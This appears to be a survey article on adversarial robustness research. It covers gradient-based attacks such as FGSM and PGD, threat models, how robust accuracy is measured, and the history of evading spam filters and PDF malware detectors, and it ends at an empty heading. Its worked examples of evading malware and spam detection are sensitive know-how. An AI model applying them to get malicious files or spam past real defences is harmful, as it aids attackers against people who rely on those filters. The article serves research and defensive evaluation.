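# Adversarial robustness research from 2013 to 2026: attacks, defences and their effect on deployed systems

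## Adversarial examples, threat models and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. An altered input that succeeds is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the usual illustration. An attacker adds noise to a photograph of a pig, too faint for a person to notice, and an image classifier then labels the photograph an airliner. Spammers and malware authors could use the same technique to evade detection.

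The US standards agency, NIST (2025), counts more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. Most of this research is on bare models, meaning models on their own, but the public uses models inside deployed systems, which are products with filters, limits, monitoring and people around the model. Did making bare models more robust make deployed systems safer?

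### How a gradient tells an attacker what to change

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a score for each possible class. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in much of the research, has ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It converts its ten scores into probabilities that add up to one and predicts the class with the highest probability. The network's parameters, or weights, determine the scores each picture gets.

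Training the network requires a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the network is on a given picture. The common choice, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. At p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and at p = 0.1 it is about 2.30. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight increases, and then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

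An attack uses the same machinery with the roles swapped, as Mądry and colleagues set out. Write θ for the weights, x for the picture, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the picture:

Training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)

Attack: keep θ fixed and choose δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y)

The attacker now takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. It has 3,072 entries, one per colour value. The attacker can make the network more wrong by raising the values whose entries are positive and lowering those whose entries are negative, since either change increases the loss.

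The lecture notes explain why changes too small to see can matter, using a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 inputs, weights all of size 0.01 and ε = 0.03, the rise is about 0.92. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by about 0.017, some 55 times less. This fits experiments on deep networks, where random noise seldom produces an adversarial example but a computed change of the same size often does.

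Many deep networks behave like weighted sums, but only over short distances, so the gradient is reliable only close to the picture where the attacker computed it. Stronger attacks therefore take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat. PGD (projected gradient descent), the standard attack of this kind, also returns the picture to the permitted range after each step.

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model and leaves its training data alone. NIST distinguishes evasion from poisoning and model extraction. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself before anyone uses it. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model to learn how it is built and doesn't need it to give a wrong answer. Poisoning and model extraction require different defences and have their own research literatures.

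### Threat models and perturbation budgets

A claim that a model is robust needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence. They argue that without one, the claim is usually either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can replace an image of a pig with an image of an airliner.

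Attackers have different goals. Some are satisfied with any wrong label, while others need a particular one (a targeted attack). A malware author only wants malicious programs to be classified as benign, and gains nothing when a harmless program is flagged as malicious.

Threat models usually limit the size of the attacker's change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed, as measured by an ℓp norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255 as the most common setting for CIFAR-10. Image files store colour values as levels from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 levels. A value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original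 and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget limits this total, and the attacker decides how to distribute the change across the image.

The two rulers can disagree completely about which changes are small. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 as the comparison:

| Change to the picture | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | Within ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | Within ℓ2 budget of 0.5 |
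|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8 levels | 0.031 | 1.74 | Yes | No |
| One value by 127 levels | 0.498 | 0.498 | No | Yes |
| Every value by 2 levels | 0.008 | 0.43 | Yes | Yes |

A defence that holds under one budget may therefore fail under the other, and an attack that goes outside the stated budget has not broken the defence, even if it is informative. The budgets assume that a small enough change never alters what a picture shows. This assumption is irrelevant to malware, where the altered program must keep working but any number of bytes can change. Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓp budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. That seems right, but a model that withstands these small changes may still misclassify a rotated picture.

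Researchers usually divide attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST also recognises grey-box attacks, which cover everything in between. Without the weights, a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient from many queries, or build a substitute model and rely on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Researchers still test mainly against white-box attackers, following an old rule in cryptography that a defence should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

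Full knowledge doesn't help an attacker much unless the attack uses it, so evaluators also ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. For example, if a defence adds fresh random noise to each input, the gradient changes at every step, and an off-the-shelf attack that follows it may fail. An adaptive attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the noise. Carlini and colleagues consider results against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

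### Robust accuracy, and why it is an upper bound

If a model correctly labels 870 of 1,000 clean test images, its clean accuracy is 87.0%. An attacker then searches for a change to each of those 870 images, within the budget, that makes the model mislabel it, and finds one for 410. The model still labels the other 460 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 46.0%. Both figures are out of all 1,000 images, so the 130 that the model got wrong from the start count as errors in each. The attack success rate is 47.1% (410 of 870) if it counts only the images that the model labelled correctly before the attack.

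*RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, lists a network from a 2018 conference paper with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues cite a standard network with no defence that has 94.78% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no change within the budget produces a wrong label. Nobody can check this directly, because at 8 levels up or down each colour value has up to 17 settings, and the number of permitted versions of one small picture is about 3,780 digits long. Researchers therefore report the share of images that survived the strongest attack they tried, which is an upper bound on the true figure. Anyone can confirm each of the 410 failures by feeding the altered picture to the model, but the 460 survivors may include images that a better attack would break. If such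 an attack breaks 60 of them next year, the measured robust accuracy drops to 40.0% even though the model hasn't changed, and no later attack can raise it again.

Attacks can miss adversarial examples for mundane reasons. Croce and Hein (2020) describe one, a rounding error, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. When a network gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. A defender can cause this by accident. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change their ranking, so the network classifies every input as before and has the same adversarial examples, but PGD may no longer find any. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model on which almost every entry of the gradient had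 vanished in this way. Dividing its scores by a constant made the attack much more effective.

They then ran AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 13 models, it gave a robust accuracy more than 10% lower than the papers had reported. A version that needs slightly more computation gave a lower figure than reported in all but one case.

Ordinary accuracy measured at 87.0% on 1,000 randomly chosen images has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way, and a second team using fresh images will get roughly the same result. Robust accuracy has that sampling error too, plus an error from the incomplete search for adversarial examples, which always makes the model look more robust than it is, by an unknown amount. More random testing doesn't fix the search error. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one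 time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but a competent adversary may find it directly.

Testing a defence therefore mostly means trying to break it, and the people best placed to do so are often its developers, who want it to hold. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to attack their own defences, and their guide lists ways to detect a weak attack. One is to keep raising the perturbation budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, so if accuracy stays above chance, the attack is faulty. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving a lower bound on accuracy under attack, but they sacrifice accuracy or require more computation.

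Even a well-measured robust accuracy figure describes only one perturbation budget, ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plot robust accuracy against ε and find that the curves of different models cross. When they moved ε away from the leaderboard's reference value under ℓ2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences changed rank by at least five places. They propose scoring whole curves, using the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in a large pool finds for each image. This gives a tighter estimate, but it is still an upper bound because an attack outside the pool could find a smaller perturbation.

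### The model and the system around it

A deployed mail filter includes many defences besides a machine-learning model. Microsoft describes the filter in Defender for Office 365 as having four phases. The first limits sending volume and checks the reputation of the server and domain a message comes from. The second verifies that the sender is who it appears to be. Only in the third phase do machine-learning models analyse the header, text and links, alongside an antivirus scanner, administrators' own rules and a sandbox that opens attachments to check what they do. In the fourth phase, after delivery, the filter checks links again when someone clicks on them and can pull back messages that turn out to be malicious, and users can report what it missed.

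In a typical robustness experiment, researchers would test the text classifier from phase three on its own, give an attacker its weights, and report a robust accuracy of, say, 46%. The product may be much safer than that figure suggests, because a spammer who fools the classifier still has to get past the rest of the system. It may also be less safe, because a message sent from a hijacked account, with harmless text and a link that turns malicious overnight, might get through without fooling the classifier.

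Facebook's defence against spam has a similar structure. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes four layers, the last of which is the classifier that judges content. The earlier ones look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual patterns of activity. A blocked spammer generally cannot tell which layer was responsible, which disrupts the query-by-query search that a black-box attack depends on. The paper also describes an attack that exploited the step that prepares images for a model, so that the picture the model received no longer showed what the original had. The model labelled the picture it received correctly.

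A model's errors can also affect other components that rely on its output. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines a file-type classifier in a working malware-detection pipeline, where a classifier error can compromise the larger pipeline. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) concludes that evidence about a model alone cannot establish the robustness of the system that contains it, and recommends that auditors also test the interactions within that system.

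Some of the gap can be measured. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which studies a classifier that helps align parts of a particle accelerator, defines robust accuracy in two ways. The first is the figure the attack software returns. For the second, the researchers rebuild each candidate as a signal, run it through the deployed pipeline, and count it as adversarial only if it still obeys the threat model and still changes the pipeline's output.

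## 2004 to 2013: spam filters, malware detectors and the first gradient attacks

The security branch of adversarial robustness research began with spam. Many statistical filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight based on how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. A word eight times as common in spam gets a weight of ln 8, about 2.1, and a word eight times as common in legitimate mail gets −2.1. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer who can't drop the sales pitch can therefore try to offset its weight by adding words that are common in legitimate mail.

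The programmer Paul Graham, who popularised Bayesian spam filters, argued in 2002 that spammers couldn't beat them by adding innocent words, because the most innocent words are the names of friends and terms from work, which differ for every recipient. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two attacks on his own filter, POPFile, that he had presented at MIT in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a spam message, and only 0.04% of the modified copies got through. In the second, he sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each with random words and a remote image that let him see whether the message had arrived. He trained a second filter on this feedback and found a small set of words that could get a message through. He considered the attack impractical, and a user can stop it by turning off remote images.

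Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, assumed a much stronger spammer who knows the filter's weights. Their naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in one collection. When the spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each message, the filter missed all 481. The legitimate mail came from a linguistics mailing list and used very different vocabulary from the spam, which probably made the attack easier.

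They then built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each incoming message, it estimates the probability that an optimal spammer produced it by disguising another message. This filter missed only 93 spam messages, but the spammer in the test made exactly the changes the filter was designed for. In one version of the experiment, the spammer and the filter kept adapting to each other and never reached a stable state. Words the spammer used came to count as evidence of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and they then lost enough of that association to be used again.

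Spammers seldom know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed that they can learn enough to evade it by sending test messages. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and changes one into the other a word at a time until the filter's decision changes. This gives two messages that differ by one word and sit on either side of the filter's threshold. The spammer then adds a dictionary word to the blocked message. If the message gets through, that word has a negative weight. The full search for a disguise that needs few word changes took a median of 9,000 to 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the word list, and a mail provider might well notice that many.

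In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how much test queries helped spammers get past filters built from 500,000 Hotmail messages. A spammer who could send test queries got half of the blocked spam through by adding 30 words to each message. Without queries, this took up to 150 words, chosen because they were common in ordinary English and rare in spam. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, since spammers were already using them. In preliminary tests, frequent retraining made the attacks less effective.

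In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) looked beyond spam and classified attacks by whether they corrupt the training data or only probe the trained model, by how specific their target is, and by whether they let intrusions through or cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. They also listed possible defences, such as randomising the classifier's boundary, but called this part speculative. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) titled their survey *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which was by then the field's name.

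### Goal, knowledge and capability

At the University of Cagliari in Sardinia, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, turned these separate attacks into a general procedure for testing a classifier before deployment. The tester first writes down a threat model with three parts:

- **Goal:** for example, to get as much spam as possible past the filter, or to get one particular message past it.
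- **Knowledge:** which of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained weights and the classifier's verdicts the attacker can see.
- **Capability:** which data and features the attacker can alter, and by how much.

Together these determine the best attack, which the tester simulates at increasing strength.

They tried this on eight linear spam filters, trained on 10,000 emails and tested on another 10,000. The simulated spammer knew the weights and could insert or disguise up to a fixed number of words per message. The best attack was therefore to work down the list of words from the largest absolute weight, inserting those with negative weights and disguising those with positive ones. Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well, so ordinary testing gave no reason to prefer one. Under attack, they all got steadily worse, and every spam message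 got through once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter. They plotted performance against attack strength in graphs called security evaluation curves.

Linear filters were an easy target because their weights show directly which words to change. Many researchers expected nonlinear classifiers to hold up better. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov published a detector for malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear version succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files. They suggested that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Biggio and Roli recall wondering what would happen if someone designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier. Such an attack can use the gradient to find which features to change, without inverting the transformation.

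### The 2013 evasion attack

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, put this idea into practice, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. They consider a detector that computes a score g(x), called the discriminant function, from a file's features x. It passes the file if the score is below zero and flags it as malicious otherwise. An attacker only needs to get just below zero, but the defender could undo that by moving the threshold slightly. The attack therefore looks for the lowest score it can reach:

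minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Here x₀ is the original malicious file, d measures the altered file's distance from it, and d_max is the perturbation budget. The distance measure, such as the number of words altered in an email, should reflect the effort a change requires from the attacker.

Take a made-up linear detector that counts three keywords in a PDF file:

g(x) = 0.8 × (/JavaScript count) − 0.5 × (/Linearized count) − 0.3 × (/PageLayout count) − 0.2

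A malicious file with three /JavaScript keywords, no /Linearized and one /PageLayout scores 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.9, so the detector flags it. Removing a /JavaScript keyword would lower the score fastest but might break the file. Adding keywords is safe, and each /Linearized lowers the score by 0.5. Adding four brings the score to −0.1, and the file passes. An attacker allowed to add ten can reach −3.1, which a small change of threshold won't catch.

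Two other files, with scores of 0.9 and 4.4, would need two and nine additions respectively. These results give a small security evaluation curve, in which the detector misses no files at a budget of zero additions, one file at two additions, two files at four and all three at nine.

A linear detector's gradient is its list of weights, so the best move is the same everywhere, but for a nonlinear detector the attacker has to recompute the gradient after each step. Training also shapes the score g only where there are training files, so its values elsewhere are more or less arbitrary. An attack that follows g downhill can enter such a region and get stuck on a flat stretch where the score is still positive.

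Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which they called mimicry, that rewards the attack for getting close to known legitimate files:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) × Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate files xᵢ that the attacker has collected. λ sets the weight given to mimicry, and h sets how quickly the reward for it fades with distance. In the PDF experiment, λ was 500, h was 10 and n was at most 50. With n at 50, a legitimate file identical to the attack file lowers F by 10, one that differs by ten keywords lowers it by 3.7, and one that differs by fifty lowers it by less than 0.1.

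The attack then runs as follows:

1. Start from the malicious file x₀.
2. Compute the gradient of F and scale it to length one, so that only its direction matters.
3. Take a small step in the opposite direction, which lowers F.
4. If the new point is further than d_max from x₀, move it back to the edge of the permitted region.
5. Repeat from step 2 until F has almost stopped falling.

PGD has the same structure. Keyword counts in PDF files are whole numbers, so the attack makes the permitted change that best matches the gradient's direction.

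All this assumes perfect knowledge of the detector. In the limited-knowledge version, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. The attacker collects files similar to the training data, submits them to the detector and trains a surrogate classifier on the labels it returns. The attack then uses the surrogate's score in place of the detector's and relies on files that evade the surrogate also evading the detector.

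### The experiment on PDF malware

The target was a detector that counts keywords describing a PDF file's internal structure, using about 100 keywords in each run. Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 benign files and split them five times into training and test sets of 500 files each. The attack could only increase the keyword counts, because removing an embedded object can corrupt a PDF file, while anyone can append a new version with extra objects. The budget d_max was the number of keywords added, up to 50.

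They set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of benign files, then measured the share of malicious files it missed. Holding the false alarm rate constant matters because a detector can catch all malware by flagging every file. But each test set had about 250 benign files, so 0.5% is about one false alarm, and the threshold depended on very few files.

The first target was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the two classes with the widest possible margin. With perfect knowledge, the attack almost always evaded it after 5 to 10 keyword additions. It mostly added the same keyword repeatedly, usually /Linearized, as in the example above. An SVM with a nonlinear kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to training examples, took more changes to evade, but the attack still succeeded.

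The attack succeeded only slightly less often when the attacker had limited knowledge of the detector and used a surrogate trained on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector had learned from. The attacker still had some advantages, since the surrogate's files came from the same collection as the detector's and the attacker knew exactly which keywords the detector counted. Someone who gathered files elsewhere and guessed the features would probably do worse. Surrogates trained on the files' true labels worked about as well as those trained on the detector's verdicts, because the detector had labelled nearly all the files correctly.

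Biggio and colleagues questioned whether a detector can reliably identify malicious PDFs from their logical structure alone. Their attack leaves the malicious code in place, so a sandbox could still catch it.

### Why neural networks first looked robust

Without the mimicry term, the neural networks in the experiment resisted the attack much better than the SVMs because their gradients were tiny for many malicious files. These networks passed their final sum h through a sigmoid function, g = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient of g contains the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 at h = 0, where g is midway between benign and malicious, but less than a millionth at h = 14, where g is almost 1 and the file is rated as almost certainly malicious. Scaling the gradient to length one preserves its direction, but each step still lowers the score so little that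 the search stops after making little progress.

The mimicry term fixed this because its gradient doesn't depend on the network. It points towards nearby legitimate files even where g is flat, so the attack can follow it to a region where g starts to fall. With mimicry, the attack evaded the neural networks far more often, under both perfect and limited knowledge. The networks hadn't changed, so they had seemed robust because the search had failed. Researchers later called this gradient masking, and it made many evaluations of deep networks overestimate their robustness.

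Adding mimicry made the attack on the linear SVM succeed less often within the same budget, because the plain gradient already gave the shortest route and mimicry forced a detour. An evaluator who tried only one version of the attack would therefore have overestimated the security of either the SVM or the neural networks.

### File constraints, security curves and later work

In this line of work, what the attacker could change depended on the application, and a malicious PDF did not have to look unaltered. Even when Biggio and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten "3" so that an SVM classified it as a "7", the limit on changes was high enough to turn 19 pixels from black to white.

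Biggio and Roli later argued that searching for the smallest successful change, which dominated early work on deep networks, suits studies of a model's sensitivity better than security tests. A real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary and will use the whole available budget. In their view, a security evaluation curve built from attacks that use the full budget assures a designer that changes up to a given size will not reduce accuracy by more than a given amount. That claim is too strong, because each point on the curve is only an upper bound on accuracy under attack. The neural networks' curves without mimicry gave this kind of false assurance.

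The 2013 paper also suggested making the classifier enclose legitimate files more tightly, so that it no longer treats empty regions as safe. An attacker would then have to imitate a real legitimate file, which may be impossible for a file that must contain an exploit. This defence would probably cause more false alarms. The Cagliari group later tried a version of it on the vision system of a humanoid robot, iCub, which had to recognise 28 objects. The system rejected images whose internal representation was far from the training examples. According to Biggio and Roli, this worked only against small changes to an image. Larger changes made the representation indistinguishable from that of another object, although a person would still have recognised the original.

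The 2013 attack produced a list of keyword counts. Building a PDF with those counts is easy, but for more complex features there may be no simple way to turn the numbers into a working file. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by altering the program itself. The attack inserts content from harmless programs at the end of the malicious one or in new sections that never run. This leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so the attacker doesn't have to run it after every change to check that it still works. The attack chooses what to insert using only the detector's responses, and it balances the chance of evasion against the amount of added content.

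Attacks could also still fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) proposed six automatic checks for such failures. One looks for missing or vanishing gradients, the fault that had protected the neural networks in 2013. Another catches attacks that find an adversarial example but return a later point that no longer fools the model. Researchers have since used security evaluation curves on image benchmarks too, as Scionis and colleagues did in 2026.

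## 2013 to 2015: small perturbations that fool deep networks

The Cagliari group attacked neural networks because a malware author might want to evade one. In December 2013, researchers from Google, New York University and elsewhere arrived at a similar attack while trying to understand what image classifiers had learned. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers expected to see changes to the background or to the shape of the object. The changes they found were almost invisible.

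### The smallest change that alters a label

For a picture x, a network f and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues posed this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r lying between 0 and 1

Here r is the change to the picture and ‖r‖₂ is its ℓ2 size. This attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen outcome, whereas the Cagliari attack searched for the lowest score within a fixed limit on the size of the change.

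Solving the problem exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so they minimised a sum instead:

c × ‖r‖ + loss(θ, x + r, l)

The first term penalises large changes, and the second falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label l. They tried different values of c to find a small r that still produced that label. For each minimisation they used L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients.

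Researchers attacked AlexNet, a deep network trained on a large collection of photographs called ImageNet. By making changes that people could hardly see, they got it to label pictures of quite different things "ostrich". They also attacked networks trained on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that adversarial changes averaging about 0.063 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced one network's accuracy to zero. The same network still got 51% of digits right under stronger random noise.

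The same altered pictures often fooled other networks, including ones with a different number of layers and ones trained on a separate set of pictures, so a quirk of one network's training couldn't explain the errors.

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples fill tiny pockets that random test pictures never fall into but that lie close to every picture. They compared these examples to the rational numbers. A real number picked at random is almost never rational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. They suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks made such pockets possible.

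### Linearity and the fast gradient sign method

A year later, two members of that team, Goodfellow and Szegedy, working with Shlens, argued nearly the opposite in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. They reasoned that tiny changes to many inputs add up in a linear model. If the model has n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, an attacker who changes each input by ε can shift the score by ε × m × n.

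For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.02 and ε = 8/255, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.0314, or about 1.9. In a two-class model that converts scores to probabilities with a sigmoid, this is enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 73% to 28%. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on the change to each value stays the same. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the same average weight and ε give a shift of about 94.

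Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers build them to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. A common component, the ReLU, passes on its input unchanged if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If a network is close enough to linear, one gradient should be enough for an attack. They called this attack the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

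x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative. If three entries are 0.3, −0.002 and 0.05 and ε is 8/255, the attack changes the three colour values by +8, −8 and +8 levels. An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so the attack can change the second value by the full amount without reducing the change allowed to the others, even though the second has little effect on the loss. FGSM needs one gradient computation per picture, while L-BFGS needs many.

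On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM made a linear classifier mislabel 99.9% of the test digits. A maxout network, a deep network built from linear pieces, mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 images, preprocessed in a way that changed the scale of the pixel values, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% at ε = 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple attack as evidence for their explanation.

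They also used linearity to explain transfer. If the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and a second network is fairly likely to fail in the same region. Networks trained for the same task should also learn similar weights and so make similar mistakes. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear and responds strongly only near particular points. This gap supports linearity as one cause of transfer, but 54.3% is still far above chance for ten digits, so there may be other causes.

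### The first adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained a network on a mixture of clean and adversarial digits. Its error on clean test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay and about 1.3% for dropout, two standard ways to reduce overfitting. But running L-BFGS throughout training was too slow for larger experiments.

FGSM made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of two losses:

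0.5 × loss(θ, x, y) + 0.5 × loss(θ, x + ε × sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)), y)

The second term is the loss on an adversarial example generated using the current weights, so the examples change as the network learns. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Enlarging the network's layers from 240 units to 1,600 raised the error to 1.14% with ordinary training but lowered it to an average of 0.782% with adversarial training.

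The effect on adversarial examples was much larger. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several other remedies, all against FGSM on MNIST at ε = 0.25:

| Remedy | Error on adversarial examples |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| Training with every pixel moved by +ε or −ε at random | 86.2% |
| Training with random noise between −ε and +ε | 90.4% |
| Combining twelve networks, with the attack aimed at all of them | 91.1% |
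| Adversarial training | 17.9% |

Random noise hardly helps because it rarely gives the network a difficult example to learn from.

The 17.9% comes from a single one-step attack, and another result in the paper suggests that this attack was too weak. A white-box attack should do at least as well as one transferred from another network, but adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made for it directly. When the trained network was wrong, its confidence still averaged 81.4%.

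### Doubts about the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score of the unaltered picture also grows with the number of inputs. In the example above, going from 3,072 inputs to 150,528 raises the attacker's shift 49-fold, but the attacker gains nothing if the picture's own score also rises 49-fold. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. At both sizes, they had to change each pixel by about 0.16 on average to fool the classifier on 99% of the digits. Enlarging the digits added little new detail, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the extra inputs carry new information.

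They also showed that linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples, by constructing a problem on which a linear classifier has none. The left half of every picture was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, so changing its answer required turning the right half visibly grey and then the opposite colour.

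Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose a classifier uses the sign of x₁ + t × x₂, and x₂ is almost zero in all the training data. A point at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 is 1 away from the decision boundary if t = 0, but only about 0.1 away if t = 10. Training can therefore tilt the boundary towards the data with almost no loss of accuracy. They found that stronger regularisation, which discourages large weights, reduced the effect in linear classifiers.

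Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested how linear networks are. A ReLU network is made up of many linear pieces, and they computed exactly where it switches from one to the next along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did, whereas both images would lie on the same piece if the linear explanation were literally true. The pieces could still have had nearly the same slope, so they compared the gradients along the line with the gradient at the original image and found an average error of more than 250%. FGSM can still work because the loss only has to rise enough to change the label, not by the amount the first gradient predicts.

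They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected the opposite, that robustness would require more nonlinear models. A nearly linear network can be robust if its slope is gentle, so steepness may matter more than linearity.

Their claim that adversarial examples fill broad regions has held up better. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 images and searched for mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was close. For an ordinarily trained network, the change needed to cross the boundary was still hard to notice in the fiftieth direction. The boundary also mostly stayed close between these directions, as expected if adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets.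 The boundaries were curved, however, and adversarial training flattened them.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) gave the linear view some theoretical support in a simple case. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, they proved that one gradient step is enough to find adversarial examples for two-layer networks with random weights. Trained deep networks are harder to analyse, and Salvatore and colleagues note that the linear account does not easily explain why multi-step attacks beat FGSM.

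Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the pictures an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class span roughly 20. Every picture would then be close to inputs that the network confidently assigns to each of the other classes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) instead blame superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so they interfere with one another. In small models, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they showed only that adversarial training changes superposition.

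### Who discovered adversarial examples?

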